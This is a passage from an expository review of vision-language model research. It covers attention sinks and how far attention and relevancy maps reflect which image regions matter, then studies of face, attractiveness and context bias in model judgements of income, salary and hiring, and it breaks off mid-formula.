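Luo and colleagues replied in October 2025 that research on sinks had mixed up two kinds. Some arise inside the language model, as Kang and colleagues describe. Others arise earlier, in the image encoder, and stay prominent when the language model receives them. Most patch vectors in LLaVA-7B's encoder have a length (norm) below 60, but three to five per image exceed 100. Inside the language model, these encoder sinks have their extreme values at positions 982, 2494 and 3263, while Kang's marker covers only 1415 and 2533. The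 masking experiment therefore probably left most encoder sinks in place, and its result may not apply to them.

Both kinds of sink look much alike on a heat map. Across 1,000 pairs of images and questions, an encoder sink drew 1.13% of the attention on average, a language-model sink 1.27% and an ordinary visual token 0.15%. Four encoder sinks together draw only about 4.5%, so most of the attention is still spread over ordinary patches. But people usually colour a heat map relative to its brightest point, so a few patches with seven or eight times the attention of an ordinary one will dominate the picture.

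Encoder sinks appear to summarise the image. Luo and colleagues stopped the visual tokens from exchanging information inside the language model and had the model convert each one into words. In 300 photographs of people, the encoder sinks gave mostly words associated with people, while ordinary tokens gave far fewer such words. In 300 photographs of cats, the encoder sinks gave words about cats.

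The researchers also trained simple classifiers to read facts about the picture from the tokens of the CLIP encoder. The classifiers named the main object (out of ten types) 86.5% of the time from the encoder sinks, compared with 51.2% from ordinary tokens. They identified which quarter of the picture the object was in only 31.0% of the time from the sinks and 29.5% from ordinary tokens, where guessing would give 25%.

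This fits the results when the researchers let a model use only one kind of token. Encoder sinks alone worked well for questions about the whole image, and removing them helped with questions about details. The researchers trained a version of LLaVA-7B to handle the two kinds separately. On questions about position, it scored 63 out of 200 with only encoder sinks and 142 with only ordinary tokens. On questions about computer code in an image, it did better with only encoder sinks, scoring 72.5 compared with 57.5.

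A bright patch of kitchen wall may therefore encode something like "people cooking", which would help a model describe the scene, but it is less likely to encode who is standing on the left. If so, encoder sinks should have little influence on which of two people a model picks, though nobody seems to have tested this.

Zhang, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen*, looked for sinks in ten newer models from four families. They counted a visual token as a sink if it lay outside the object in question and drew at least 100 times the attention it would get if attention within the image were spread evenly. In seven of the ten models, at the layer where these sinks were strongest, a handful of them held between a quarter and four fifths of the attention within the image.

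The researchers then changed the sinks' keys so that the sinks no longer attracted attention, but left their content alone. In the four affected models that use full attention in every layer, the freed attention went back to a sink in the text, and accuracy changed by at most three percentage points. The attention maps changed far more than the answers. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the brightest patch was almost never on the object in question before the edit, but was on it in 47% of pictures afterward. In InternVL3.5-8B, the figure rose from 0% to 72%.

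This is the best evidence that attention on the background doesn't mean the model ignored the person. The questions came from V*, a benchmark about small details in large photographs, and Qwen3-VL-8B got about 73% of them right both before and after the edit. The model was already using the objects, even though its raw attention map peaked elsewhere.

Google's Gemma-4 models are an exception. Most of their layers can attend only to nearby tokens, and the sink in the text is too far away, so a few image tokens act as sinks instead. Unlike the idle sinks, these tokens have values of ordinary size and contribute most of the attention output in those layers. A bright background patch in Gemma-4 may therefore be a sink and still affect the answer.

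Zhang and colleagues attribute sinks mainly to the language model. InternVL3-8B and InternVL3.5-8B share an image encoder but have different language models, and sinks took 2% of the attention within the image in one and 24% in the other. This seems to contradict Luo and colleagues, but the two groups may be measuring different tokens. Zhang's threshold for a sink is 100 times an even share of attention, so most of Luo's encoder sinks, which average about seven times an ordinary token's share, may fall below it.

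A region's position in the frame also affects how much attention it gets. *Look Where You Say You're Looking* (2026) tested four recent models on 1,800 image-question pairs and found that attention concentrated disproportionately along the border of the image. The border is background in most photographs of people, so we should expect some attention there whatever the question is.

### Do relevancy maps have the same problem?

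All this evidence about sinks concerns raw attention, including what Luo and colleagues call a "relevance map", which shows raw attention inside the image encoder. There seems to be no published test of how bright sinks are in relevancy maps like those LVLM-Interpret produces.

The formula gives a reason to expect that idle sinks would be dim. If $v_j$ is the value vector of token $j$, $y$ is the score of the answer word and $g_i$ is the gradient of $y$ with respect to a head's output for token $i$, then raising the attention weight $\alpha_{ij}$ changes $y$ at the rate

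$$\frac{\partial y}{\partial \alpha_{ij}}=g_i\cdot v_j$$

An idle sink has a value vector close to zero, so its gradient is also close to zero. The relevancy rule multiplies the attention weight by that gradient, which leaves almost nothing even when the weight is very large. Encoder sinks that carry information about a person could still appear bright, as could the sinks in Gemma-4, because their value vectors aren't close to zero. A bright background in a relevancy map is therefore better evidence than one in a raw attention map that something there affected the answer, but it still doesn't show whether the model used the background itself or information about the person stored there.

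*AnswerMap* (2026) tested how well several kinds of map predict the effect of hiding part of a picture. For each question that Qwen3-VL-4B had answered correctly, the researchers divided the picture into 64 cells, greyed out the eight that a map rated highest, and asked again. Attention rollout, one of the methods tested, combines the averaged attention of successive layers without using gradients. Occlusion, another method, hides one cell at a time and records how the answer shifts, without looking inside the model. The table gives the percentage of answers that changed for questions about text in pictures (TextVQA) and about objects and their relations (GQA).

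| How the researchers chose the hidden cells | TextVQA | GQA |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 48.8 | 18.2 |
| Relevancy map | 36.8 | 17.1 |
| Raw attention, best layer | 18.8 | 3.0 |
| Attention rollout | 9.5 | 3.4 |
| At random | 8.2 | 4.5 |

On GQA, hiding the patches with the most raw attention did no more damage than hiding patches at random. Relevancy maps did about four times better than chance on both GQA and TextVQA. But almost two thirds of the TextVQA answers survived when the region the relevancy map rated highest was hidden. The hidden cells may not have contained the evidence, or the rest of the picture may have provided enough information to answer. *AnswerMap* cites other work from 2026 in which the model often didn't need any single attended region. Blurring the cells instead of greying them gave nearly the same TextVQA results, so the grey squares themselves don't cause the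 effect.

Raw attention is sometimes a better guide than this. Mann and colleagues did find that accuracy fell when they hid the 30% of patches that received the most attention. *VAttnPO* (2026) took attention from a single layer of Qwen3-VL-8B and found that the effect of masking a token varied with its attention rank, even after accounting for its position.

Training can make attention match the evidence much more closely. *Decompose, Look, and Reason* (2026) describes a model with a component trained to find the relevant regions. Hiding the regions this component attended to cut accuracy on V* from 83.8% to 36.5%, while hiding random regions cut it only to 77.7%. How far to trust an attention map therefore depends on the model, the layer and the training, and the only way to find out is to mask parts of the image and measure how the answers change.

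Predicting whether an answer is right is a different task, and attention barely helps with it. *Visuals Lie, Consistency Speaks* (2026) trained a classifier on 11 features of the attention pattern, and the classifier was right only 52 to 55% of the time, where chance is about 50%. These studies mostly used questions with a correct answer, such as what a sign says. A question like "Whom should I hire?" has no correct answer, but researchers can still measure whether hiding part of the image changes the model's choice.

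### Testing a bright patch

An easy first check is to keep the picture and ask an unrelated question. If the patch goes dark, its brightness depended at least partly on the original question. If it stays bright, it may be a sink, but it could also be a part of the scene that matters for both questions, so trying several unrelated questions is useful.

The next step is to check for the markers of a sink, which depend on the model. Kang's threshold of 20 suits LLaVA-1.5-7B, but Luo and colleagues used 4 for InternVL2.5-4B and 25 for one of the small models they tested. Zhang and colleagues found that the size of a token's vector separates sinks from other tokens in some model families but not in others. The direction of the token's key worked in all seven of their models with sinks, where a sink's key points the same way as the key of the sink in the text. A match shows that the patch attracts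 attention for reasons unrelated to the question, but the model may still use the patch, as Gemma-4 does.

The third step is to mask the patch in two ways. One is to block its token so that the text tokens can't attend to it, as Kang and colleagues did. This removes everything the token carries, including anything the encoder mixed in from the person. The other is to grey out the patch's pixels before the picture enters the encoder, which removes only what that part of the picture shows. Comparing the results can separate reliance on the background itself from reliance on information about the person carried by the background token, which a heat map can't do.

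| Block the token | Grey out the pixels | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| No change | No change | The patch is idle, or other patches hold the same information |
| Change | No change | The token carried information from elsewhere, perhaps from the person |
| Change | Change | The model used what the patch shows |
| No change | Change | What the patch shows reached the answer through other tokens |

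A "change" here has to be bigger than the one caused by masking random patches of the same size, since random masking alone altered 8.2% of the TextVQA answers above. Comparing the probabilities of the two options is also better than comparing the final choices, because a probability can change a lot without reversing the choice. If several background patches are bright, one should mask them together as well as one at a time, in case masking one has little effect while the others are still visible.

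The last test is to mask the person and leave the background unchanged. A plain rectangle is better than a cut-out that follows the body, because an outline can still reveal hair, build and clothing. If the model's choice stays the same, it wasn't relying on how the person looked. If the choice changes, the person mattered, regardless of where the attention map was bright.

### The chess picture

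Raj and colleagues took the background highlights on their chess map as a sign of poor grounding. Idle attention sinks might explain some of the highlights, but probably not all of them, because a relevancy map should dim sinks and the highlights were widespread, whereas sinks are few. However, LVLM-Interpret's smoothing can spread a few bright patches into large blobs.

Highlighting spread across the image might also mean that the image had little effect on the answer. If nearly all the relevance lies in the words of the question, the image scores are all small, and colouring them relative to the largest image score makes slight differences look important. LVLM-Interpret can compare the text and image scores, so this is easy to check first.

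Suppose the picture shows two people, each at a chessboard, and the model picks the one on the left for a chess role with a probability of 0.70. (The probabilities in this example are invented.) A researcher would ask the model a different question about the picture, such as how many boards there are, and check whether the same parts of the background get high attention. The researcher would then look for sink markers. LLaVA-1.6-7B comes in versions built on different language models, so if that was the model used, positions 1415 and 2533 may not be the right ones to check.

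The masking step should treat both halves of the picture alike, because hiding only the left-hand room could put the left-hand player at a disadvantage. If blocking the bright background tokens on both sides lowers the probability from 0.70 to 0.69, and blocking random tokens does the same, the model probably made little use of the background tokens despite the attention on them. If the probability falls to 0.55 instead, the tokens mattered, and the next step is to grey out the same areas of the picture. If the probability then stays at 0.70, the tokens were carrying information from somewhere else, most likely the players or the boards. If it falls to 0.55 again, the rooms themselves were influencing the choice; for example, one player could have a bookcase behind him and the other a bare wall.

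We could now hide both players and leave the rooms and boards visible. If the probability stays at 0.70, the model ignored how the players looked, and its preference came from their surroundings or from the names of the two groups in the answer options. Asking the question without a picture would help separate these two explanations. If the probability drops to about 0.50, the preference depended on the players, even though the map highlighted the background.

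That second result would reflect worse on the model. A player's face doesn't show who is better at chess, but the position on the board might, so it is strange to fault a model for "poor grounding" because it didn't attend to the people. Masking a whole person also removes the face, clothes, posture and hands together, so it can't show whether the face alone was enough.

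## Does changing only a person's face change the answer?

Changing only the face can change the answer. The effect is very large when a model must pick which of two people looks richer, but much less consistent when it sets a salary for someone whose biography it can read. This evidence comes from edited pictures, because the effect of a face can't be separated from the effect of everything around it in ordinary photographs.

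### What ordinary photographs mix together

*VisBias* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2025) uses 700 photographs from Google Images, ten for each combination of two genders, five races and seven occupations. Each occupation is equally represented in every group, so a group can't look richer just because it contains more lawyers. But the photographs can differ in almost any other way. When models described them, GPT-4o used "wig" and "barrister" unusually often for White people, presumably because some of the White lawyers were wearing British court dress. Gemini 1.5 Pro used "nba" unusually often for men, and its typical words included the surnames of two basketball stars, "embiid" for Black people and "nowitzki" for White people.

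If a model answers that the men in these pictures earn more than the women, the answer may depend on their faces, their suits or the quality of the photograph. The model may also have recognised one of the people as a known multimillionaire.

### Ten faces for one photograph

*Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos*, by Chen, Huang and colleagues, avoids this by keeping the photograph and changing the face. The researchers chose 48 real photographs, eight each of CEOs, doctors, lawyers, teachers, nurses and cooks. They used Google's image editor Nano Banana Pro to make ten versions of each photograph, with one man and one woman for each of five apparent races or ethnicities (Asian, Black, Latino, Middle Eastern and White). They told it to keep the background, clothes, pose, expression, lighting and approximate age. The researchers call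 the 480 resulting images FOCUS and the tests they built on them REFLECT. Earlier sets of matched images, such as PAIRS and SocialCounterfactuals (both 2024), used generated scenes, which may look less like the pictures people upload.

FOCUS leaves out the original photographs, so every image in it has been edited. Traces that editing leaves on all images therefore can't favour one group, but uneven changes could. The researchers found that the face changed about six times as much as the rest of the picture. In 12.1% of images, the expression differed from the usual one among versions of the same photograph. Dropping those images barely changed the results when the model was asked whom it would rather approach in the street, the question where a smile should matter most.

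Some edits also put a woman's face on a man's body, or the reverse. The gender gap in estimated salaries was 0.148 on the study's scale for these images and 0.112 for images where face and body matched. The mismatch may therefore widen the gap, but the gap also exists without it.

### Choosing between two versions

In the first REFLECT task, a model sees two versions of the same photograph and must answer "A" or "B". One question asks which person appears more likely to have a higher income, another asks the same about education, and a third asks which person the model would feel more comfortable approaching for directions. Each photograph has ten versions, which make 45 pairs, for a total of 2,160 pairs per question. The researchers show each pair in both orders and keep it only if the model picks the same person both times. A group's win rate is the share of kept pairs including someone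 from that group in which the model picks someone from the group. This is the same measure as VIGNETTE's selection frequency, but calculated only over the kept pairs.

White men, for example, appear in nine pairs per photograph, or 432 in total. If a model gave consistent answers for 400 of these pairs and picked the White man in 300 of those, the win rate for White men would be 75%. Win rates for broader groups are harder to interpret. A pair of two men counts as a win for men whichever one the model picks, so men would have a win rate of 64% even if the model had no preference. The study's main gender comparison avoids this by using only pairs of a man and a woman of the same race, so a model with no preference would give men a win rate of 50%.

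To summarise all 45 pairings of groups, the researchers calculate how far the average pairing is from an even split:

$$\mathrm{Pol}=\frac{1}{45}\sum_{i<j}\left|w_{ij}-0.5\right|$$

Here $w_{ij}$ is the share of kept pairs in which group $i$ beats group $j$. The score is 0 if every pairing splits evenly and 0.5 if every pairing has one group that always wins. Chen and colleagues report it for four models.

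| Model | Income | Education | Perceived safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.434 | 0.423 | 0.176 |
| GPT-5 | 0.418 | 0.393 | 0.221 |
| Llama-3.2-90B | 0.391 | 0.180 | 0.260 |
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 0.380 | 0.246 | 0.290 |

Gemini's score of 0.434 for income means that the average pairing split about 93 to 7, and its 0.176 for safety means a split of about 68 to 32. With at most 48 photographs per pairing, a model with no preferences would score roughly 0.06 or 0.07 by chance. Even the lowest score in the table is above that, so all of the scores reflect real preferences.

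The models favoured men on questions about income and women on questions about safety, so they don't have a general preference for male faces. On income, they usually favoured White men, and they often favoured nearly every other group over Black women. We'd expect the same face to help with one question and hurt with another if it evokes stereotypes about particular qualities.

The prompt's wording limits what these results can show. The prompt tells the model that it is taking part in a study of stereotypes and should "approximate how people in society might intuitively judge others based on appearance". A model could follow that instruction, pick the White man as the richer person, and still treat everyone equally when asked to make a decision of its own. The scores are good evidence that models can apply stereotypes to a face, but weaker evidence that they do so without being told to.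 Other wordings gave nearly the same results, but they changed only how the prompt described the relationship between the two pictures.

They also discarded 19.2% of the pairs, including 35% of those about safety. In about seven in eight of the discarded pairs, the model refused to answer, which may well be the right response to such a question. In the rest, it changed its choice when the order changed. Leaving out these pairs makes the preferences look stronger. If each counted as a tie, a score of 0.434 for income would fall to about 0.38, and 0.176 for safety to about 0.11. This correction is rough because the published discard counts add up to one model's worth of pairs, and other models may have refused more or less often.

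### Judging one picture at a time

In the second task, the model sees a single picture and picks one of six salary brackets or one of four education levels. The prompt doesn't mention stereotypes, but it tells the model to answer only from the person's appearance. DeepSeek-VL2, the fifth model in the study, gave almost the same answer every time, which left four models to compare. On average, all four put men in higher salary brackets than women, and White people in higher brackets than people of most other races.

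The results for education were less consistent. GPT-5 rated women as more educated than men, although in the paired task it had tended to pick the man. The reversal may come from the request to imitate society's judgements or from the change from two pictures to one, but the study doesn't test these separately.

The small number of photographs matters more in the single-picture task than in the paired task. The researchers resampled the 48 photographs to see how much each result depended on which ones were used. In the paired task, 11 of 12 gender effects and 10 of 12 race effects were clearly different from zero, compared with only one of eight gender gaps and four of eight race gaps in the single-picture task. Every model's salary brackets favor men, but for most models the gap is too small to establish with 48 photographs.

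A check with a second image editor, from OpenAI, supports the same conclusion. The researchers remade 120 of the images with it and compared the gender gaps in each occupation. For three of the six combinations of model and question, the gap favored the same gender with both editors only half the time, no better than chance. This check used only two photographs per occupation, so small gaps could easily reverse.

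The researchers also asked for a short reason with each answer. Most of the reasons mentioned contextual cues (57% for salary and 65% for education), but the context was the same in all ten versions, so it couldn't explain any difference in the answers. The reasons may still be accurate about what mattered most, since a large office suggests a high salary whoever is sitting in it. But someone reading them to check for bias would miss the effect of the face.

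### How much of the gap comes from context?

Chen and colleagues compared Gemini's answers on FOCUS with its answers on the VisBias photographs. For each group, they measured the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the distribution of Gemini's answers for that group and the distribution for all groups combined. The divergence is 0 when the two distributions are identical.

| Group and question | VisBias | FOCUS |
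|---|---|---|
| Women, salary | 7.5 | 4.2 |
| Men, salary | 11.7 | 4.7 |
| Women, education | 4.0 | 0.8 |
| Men, education | 7.0 | 0.8 |
| Five races, salary | 6.8 to 25.8 | 2.1 to 4.7 |
| Five races, education | 0.1 to 9.5 | 0.4 to 4.9 |

Scores such as 11.7 and 4.7 can't be raw values, because the divergence never exceeds 1. Huang and colleagues report multiplying their scores by 1,000, and the FOCUS scores must use the same scale, since unscaled values elsewhere in the FOCUS study are around 0.01. The differences are modest. On a question with two equally common answers, a score of 11.7 would mean that the model gives one of them for a group about 65% of the time instead of 50%, and 4.7 would mean about 60%.

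The gender differences are smaller when men and women share the same clothes and surroundings, which suggests that a good part of what looks like gender bias in ordinary photographs comes from context. But the two image sets also differ in other ways. VisBias includes firefighters and basketball players, which FOCUS doesn't, and a model that recognises an NBA star has a good reason to choose the top salary bracket. Editing only the faces in the VisBias photographs would give a cleaner comparison.

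For salary, all five racial groups have lower scores on FOCUS, but for education, Black, Latino and Middle Eastern people have higher ones. Some of these scores may be mostly noise. FOCUS has 96 images per race, and if they were independent, random variation alone could produce a score of about 5 on the salary question. Matching the scenes should reduce that noise, but the study doesn't report by how much.

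Context can also reduce the effect of a face. *Bias at the End of the Score* (2026) tested reward models, which rate pictures instead of answering questions about them, on several sets of matched images. Race and gender affected the ratings less in a set that showed uniforms and backgrounds. This is compatible with the VisBias comparison, because surroundings add to the gap between groups when they differ by group, but give a model information other than the face to use when they are the same for everyone.

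### Setting a salary from a biography and a face

The third task is the closest to a real decision. The model plays a hiring manager, reads a short biography, sees one of the portraits and recommends a salary in dollars. There are 50 biographies for each occupation, without names or gendered pronouns, and the researchers combined each one with all 80 portraits for that occupation, which makes 24,000 cases. The gap for a race $r$ is

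$$\mathrm{Gap\%}(r)=\left(\frac{\mu_r}{\mu_{\text{White}}}-1\right)\times 100\%$$

where $\mu_r$ is the average salary the model recommends for that race. If a model recommended an average of $200,000 for White faces and $190,000 for Black faces with the same biographies, the gap would be −5%. For gender, the researchers compare men with women in the same way.

The gaps varied a lot between occupations and models. They were largest for CEOs, where some models recommended much less for people who weren't White. In other occupations, the gaps were smaller or even reversed. Gender gaps were usually smaller than race gaps. For the three models whose results the study reports, the table shows the p-value, which is the probability of seeing differences between races at least this large if the face had no effect.

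| Occupation | Llama-3.2-90B | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| CEO | 0.019 | 0.133 | 0.478 |
| Cook | <0.001 | 0.474 | <0.001 |
| Doctor | 0.041 | 0.039 | 0.942 |
| Lawyer | <0.001 | 0.867 | 0.808 |
| Nurse | 0.003 | 0.167 | 0.008 |
| Teacher | <0.001 | 0.083 | 0.020 |
| All six | <0.001 | 0.055 | 0.470 |

Llama's recommendations depended on race in every occupation, and Gemini's did for cooks, nurses and teachers. For GPT-5, only the result for doctors had a p-value below the usual threshold of 0.05, and with six tests, a result like that would occur by chance about a quarter of the time. For gender, only three of the 18 results were below the threshold, and none were GPT-5's.

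The large CEO gaps are therefore less well established than some of the others. A few recommendations of several million dollars can shift an average substantially, so a large gap may come from a handful of answers. The combined row can also hide gaps, because a penalty in one occupation can offset a bonus in another. Chen and colleagues conclude that disparities persist even when only the face changes. The results support this well for Llama and for some occupations with Gemini, but this task gives little evidence of it for GPT-5, even though GPT-5's answers about income were among the most polarised in the paired task.

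### Making the same person more attractive

Faces differ in attractiveness as well as race and gender. *Beauty and the Bias* (Gulati, D'Incà and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models show a halo effect, in which one good impression spreads to unrelated qualities. The study used photographs of 462 people with neutral expressions, matching clothes and plain backgrounds, and ran each one through a beauty filter from a popular selfie app, giving 924 images, two of each person. At least 25 people had rated each image. The filter raised the attractiveness rating of 96.1% of the faces and lowered none.

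Seven open models, with between 4 and 13 billion parameters, then answered 91 questions about the person in each picture: 39 about jobs, 41 about traits and hobbies, and 11 about conditions such as being rich or poor. For each question, the models had to pick one of two options, such as "confident" or "insecure". Each model answered each question 12 times per picture, with the options in different orders and with different random seeds.

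The abstract reports a halo effect in 94.8% of the 33 scenarios that set a good trait against a bad one, and an effect of attractiveness in 86.2% of all scenarios. The results section of the published version gives 92.6% and 83.8%, which match its tables. The 92.6% includes four cases in which the filter made the good trait less likely, three in DeepSeek and one in Qwen2. Without them, the halo effect appears in 210 of 231 combinations of model and scenario, or 91%.

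These percentages include every statistically detectable effect, however small. Some effects were large. Mistral's Pixtral model chose "confident" 82% of the time with the filter and 42% without it. Gemma 3 chose "professional" over "amateur" 54% of the time with the filter and 10% without it. Others hardly mattered, such as Phi-3.5 choosing "thoughtful" over "rushed" 99% of the time instead of 97%. Honesty was one of the traits least affected. Its largest change was 11 points, in Pixtral, and two models showed no detectable change.

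Gulati and colleagues note that beauty filters, besides making people more attractive, make them look younger and can make faces of different races look more alike. The models also chose "happy" over "sad" more often for the filtered faces. This could be part of the halo effect, or the filter may have made neutral mouths look slightly like smiles. A useful control would be a filter that alters the face just as much without making it more attractive. If the answers still moved towards the good traits, attractiveness wouldn't be the explanation.

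The effect was stronger for women than for men in all seven models. The study couldn't include commercial models because the licences for the photographs forbid sending them to an outside service. *Blinded by Context* (2025), a separate study of hiring, also found that applicants' photographs can produce halo effects.

If Nano Banana Pro drew the White men in FOCUS as more attractive than the Black women, some of the apparent effect of race and gender would be an effect of attractiveness. Chen and colleagues checked the faces' expressions but don't report checking their attractiveness. Having people rate the 480 faces would show whether attractiveness differs between the groups.

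*StylisticBias* (2026) separates such cues more finely. It uses 500 generated faces with 50 versions of each, every version changing one attribute while keeping the person recognisable, for a total of 25,000 images. A few visual cues accounted for most of the bias. Mostly the same cues affected different models, but the effects were weaker in larger models. If that trend continues, the newest models should show smaller gaps than GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both from 2025, but they would still respond to the same features of a face.

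## Do clothes and surroundings change how the same face is judged?

Clothes and surroundings can change how a model judges the same face. In the main study of this question, GPT-4o scored job applicants about two points higher, on a scale from 10 to 50, when their picture was an office portrait than when it showed them cooking. For some other models, having a picture mattered more than what it showed.

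### A résumé with a picture attached

In *Blinded by Context*, Kim, Ryu and colleagues (2025) kept the face the same and changed everything around it, the reverse of the face-swapping experiments. They described three jobs at an invented technology company (interface designer, backend developer and regulatory specialist) and had GPT-4o write a mediocre and a weak résumé for each, without names or real institutions. A model scored each résumé alone, then scored it again with a picture of the applicant from social media.

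The pictures show 25 scenes, from a studio portrait to snowboarding. An image generator that can keep a face consistent made 20 pictures of each scene for each of six groups (Asian, Black and White men and women), 3,000 in total. The researchers designed the pictures to reveal nothing about the applicant's ability to do the job.

The score is the sum of ten ratings from 1 to 5, so it runs from 10 to 50. Two ratings cover education, three cover skills, two cover experience, and three cover personal qualities such as communication. A picture of someone on a rooftop shouldn't affect most of these. The exception is the rating for "overall professional impression", whose scale mentions professional appearance. A formal portrait is arguably evidence for that rating, but the rating can change the total by at most four points.

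The table shows the average change in total score when the model also saw a picture. Each column for a type of scene averages five of the scenes that Kim and colleagues report results for.

| Model | Formal portrait | Working | Casual | Outdoor hobby | Indoor hobby | Lowest and highest scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.5 | 1.3 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 | −0.2 to 1.9 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2.3 | 1.9 | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.3 to 2.6 |
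| LLaVA-OneVision-72B | 4.6 | 4.4 | 4.5 | 3.7 | 4.3 | 3.5 to 5.7 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2.3 | 0.9 to 2.8 |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 1.7 | 2.2 | 1.7 | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.4 to 2.6 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | −1.0 | 0.7 | 1.1 | 1.5 | 1.2 | −1.4 to 2.3 |
| InternVL2.5-26B | −0.7 | −0.7 | −0.7 | −0.7 | −0.7 | −0.8 to −0.6 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.2 to 1.0 |

LLaVA-OneVision-72B, which looks by far the most biased, had its score rise by at least 3.5 points whatever the picture showed. The scene can account for only the 2.2-point gap between its lowest result (snowboarding) and its highest (a rooftop portrait). GPT-4o has almost the same gap, although its scores rose much less overall. Some of each gap is chance, since the highest and lowest of 25 averages would differ even if the scene had no effect.

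GPT-4o followed the pattern we might expect from a human recruiter, with formal portraits and work scenes at the top and hobbies near zero. Qwen2-VL-7B showed nearly the opposite pattern and scored applicants with formal portraits lower than those with no picture. InternVL2.5-26B lowered its scores by about the same amount for every scene, so its scores depended on whether there was a picture but hardly at all on what the picture showed.

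The separate ratings help show which changes are unreasonable. A rooftop portrait raised LLaVA-OneVision-72B's two education ratings by an average of 0.77 points each, even though the résumé states the applicant's education and the portrait adds no information about it. The same portrait raised GPT-4o's education ratings by only 0.03. An office portrait raised GPT-4o's score by 1.9 points, and 0.9 of those came from the three skills ratings, which include professional impression. Part of GPT-4o's response to formal portraits may therefore be a fair answer to a question about appearance.

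### Why would any picture help?

Every comparison is with a résumé that has no picture, so the 3.5-point rise could have several causes. The model may give higher scores to applications that contain more material. The face itself may also raise the score, because Kim and colleagues deliberately made all the faces good-looking. They had GPT-4o check six facial features and give an overall rating, and kept only faces it rated "superior". Prominent wrinkles or a wide nose could disqualify a face.

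Making every face attractive keeps attractiveness from varying between scenes, which makes sense when testing the effect of the scene. But it doesn't separate the rise from having any picture from the effect of an attractive face. Gulati and colleagues found that a beauty filter alone made models choose words such as "confident" and "professional" more often. Attaching a landscape or a picture of a plain-looking person to the résumé would help separate these explanations.

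The scenes also differ in clothing, pose and activity. The portraits show formal clothes, and the snowboarders presumably wear ski jackets. So when GPT-4o scores an applicant higher for an office portrait, the suit may affect the score more than the office does.

Kim and colleagues also tested written descriptions of hobbies and concluded that pictures cause stronger halo effects than text. That comparison is uneven, because the pictures include formal portraits and the texts don't, and the two tests used mostly different models. Eight hobbies appear in both forms, and two models were tested on both. For those hobbies, GPT-4o's score rose by an average of 0.2 points with either form. GPT-4o-mini's rose by 0.9 with a picture and 0.1 with a text, so the conclusion holds for GPT-4o-mini but barely for GPT-4o.

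The study's results by race and gender should be read with caution because they conflict with its main results. In the results by race and gender, LLaVA-OneVision-7B scores White men about 0.8 points higher than White women, and InternVL2.5-8B lowers its scores for every group in every scene. In the main results, however, InternVL2.5-8B raises its scores in 21 of 25 scenes. The main figures are multiples of 1/360, which suggests about 360 answers per scene, but using all 120 pictures with six résumés and three runs would give 2,160. The main results may therefore cover only some of the faces, which could explain part of the conflict.

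### When does a higher score count as a halo effect?

Kim and colleagues don't count every higher score as a halo effect. They also require evidence that the picture worked by drawing the model's reasoning away from the résumé. To measure this, they split the written explanation into clauses and turn each clause, and each part of the résumé, into a vector that represents its meaning. The irrelevance score is

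$$I=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(1-\max_j\cos(e_i,r_j)\right)^{2}$$

where $N$ is the number of clauses, $e_i$ is the vector of clause $i$ and $r_j$ is the vector of résumé part $j$. The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way. If an explanation has two clauses, one with a best match of 0.9 and one with a best match of 0.4, they contribute 0.01 and 0.36, and $I$ is 0.185.

This measures distance from the résumé, not irrelevance to the job. "The role requires five years of experience" is highly relevant, but it could score as irrelevant because it comes from the job description.

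The researchers then use mediation analysis, which splits the total effect of the picture, $T$, into two parts:

$$T=ab+c$$

Here $a$ is how much the picture raises the irrelevance score, and $b$ is how much the applicant's score rises per unit of the irrelevance score when the presence of a picture is held fixed. The indirect effect is the product of $a$ and $b$, and the direct effect, $c$, is the rest of the total effect. For example, if a picture raises the irrelevance score by 0.05 and $b$ is 20, the indirect effect is 1 point. If the total effect is 1.8 points, the direct effect is 0.8 points.

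The study reports a halo effect when the total and indirect effects are statistically significant and the direct effect is not, and it takes this to mean that irrelevant material explains the whole change. But a non-significant effect isn't necessarily zero. In the example above, the 95% confidence interval for the direct effect might run from −0.1 to 1.7, which includes zero, so the result would count as a halo effect. With more data, the interval might narrow to between 0.4 and 1.2, and the result would no longer count as one, even though the model and its bias were the same.

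Under this rule, GPT-4o has a halo effect for a picture at a whiteboard, which added 1.7 points, but not for one at a podium, which added 1.8. GPT-4o-mini raised its score more than GPT-4o did in all 25 scenes, but only one of its increases meets the rule, compared with five of GPT-4o's. The number of halo effects is therefore a poor guide to which models are most biased.

It's also unclear why a direct effect should count against a halo effect. The researchers designed the pictures to contain nothing relevant to the job, so a rise in the competence score is unwarranted whether or not the explanation mentions the picture. It is arguably worse if the model raises the score and then bases its explanation entirely on the résumé, because nobody reading the explanation would notice the bias.

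The analysis also assumes that the reasoning influences the ratings, but in the questionnaire the ten ratings come first and the reasoning comes last. If the model answered in that order, the written reasoning couldn't have affected the ratings. The irrelevance score might still reflect something inside the model that influenced both.

### The café in the background

Kim and colleagues also made 120 silent five-second video clips of a White man in a remote job interview, set in a café, a house or an office. By the study's criterion, the café clips produced halo effects in five of seven models. The score rose by 0.5 to 2.2 points in four of these models and fell by 0.6 in Gemini 2.0 Flash. The researchers suggest that informal settings may be especially effective at biasing a model's judgement.

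However, the comparison is again with a résumé alone, so it measures the combined effect of the video, the man and the café. A more informative comparison is between the café and the office. The café gave a higher score than the office in four models and a lower one in three, including GPT-4o, where the café added 0.5 points and the office added 0.9. The videos therefore give little evidence that models in general favour or penalise a café.

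### A pink hat

*Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji, 2026) studies how models guess the gender of people whose faces and bodies don't reveal it, and isolates the effect of clothing by changing a single garment. The researchers used an image generator to make 60 pictures for each of 15 occupations, showing faceless or obscured figures at work, and one person checked the pictures for visible signs of gender.

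The study measures gender associations inside the model with a score called LALS, for Latent Association Leaning Score. The researchers take the vector of a visual token at some layer of the language model and project it into the space the model uses for words. They then find the 20 closest words in a balanced list of female terms ("woman", "mother") and male terms ("man", "father"). For token $t$ at layer $\ell$, the score is

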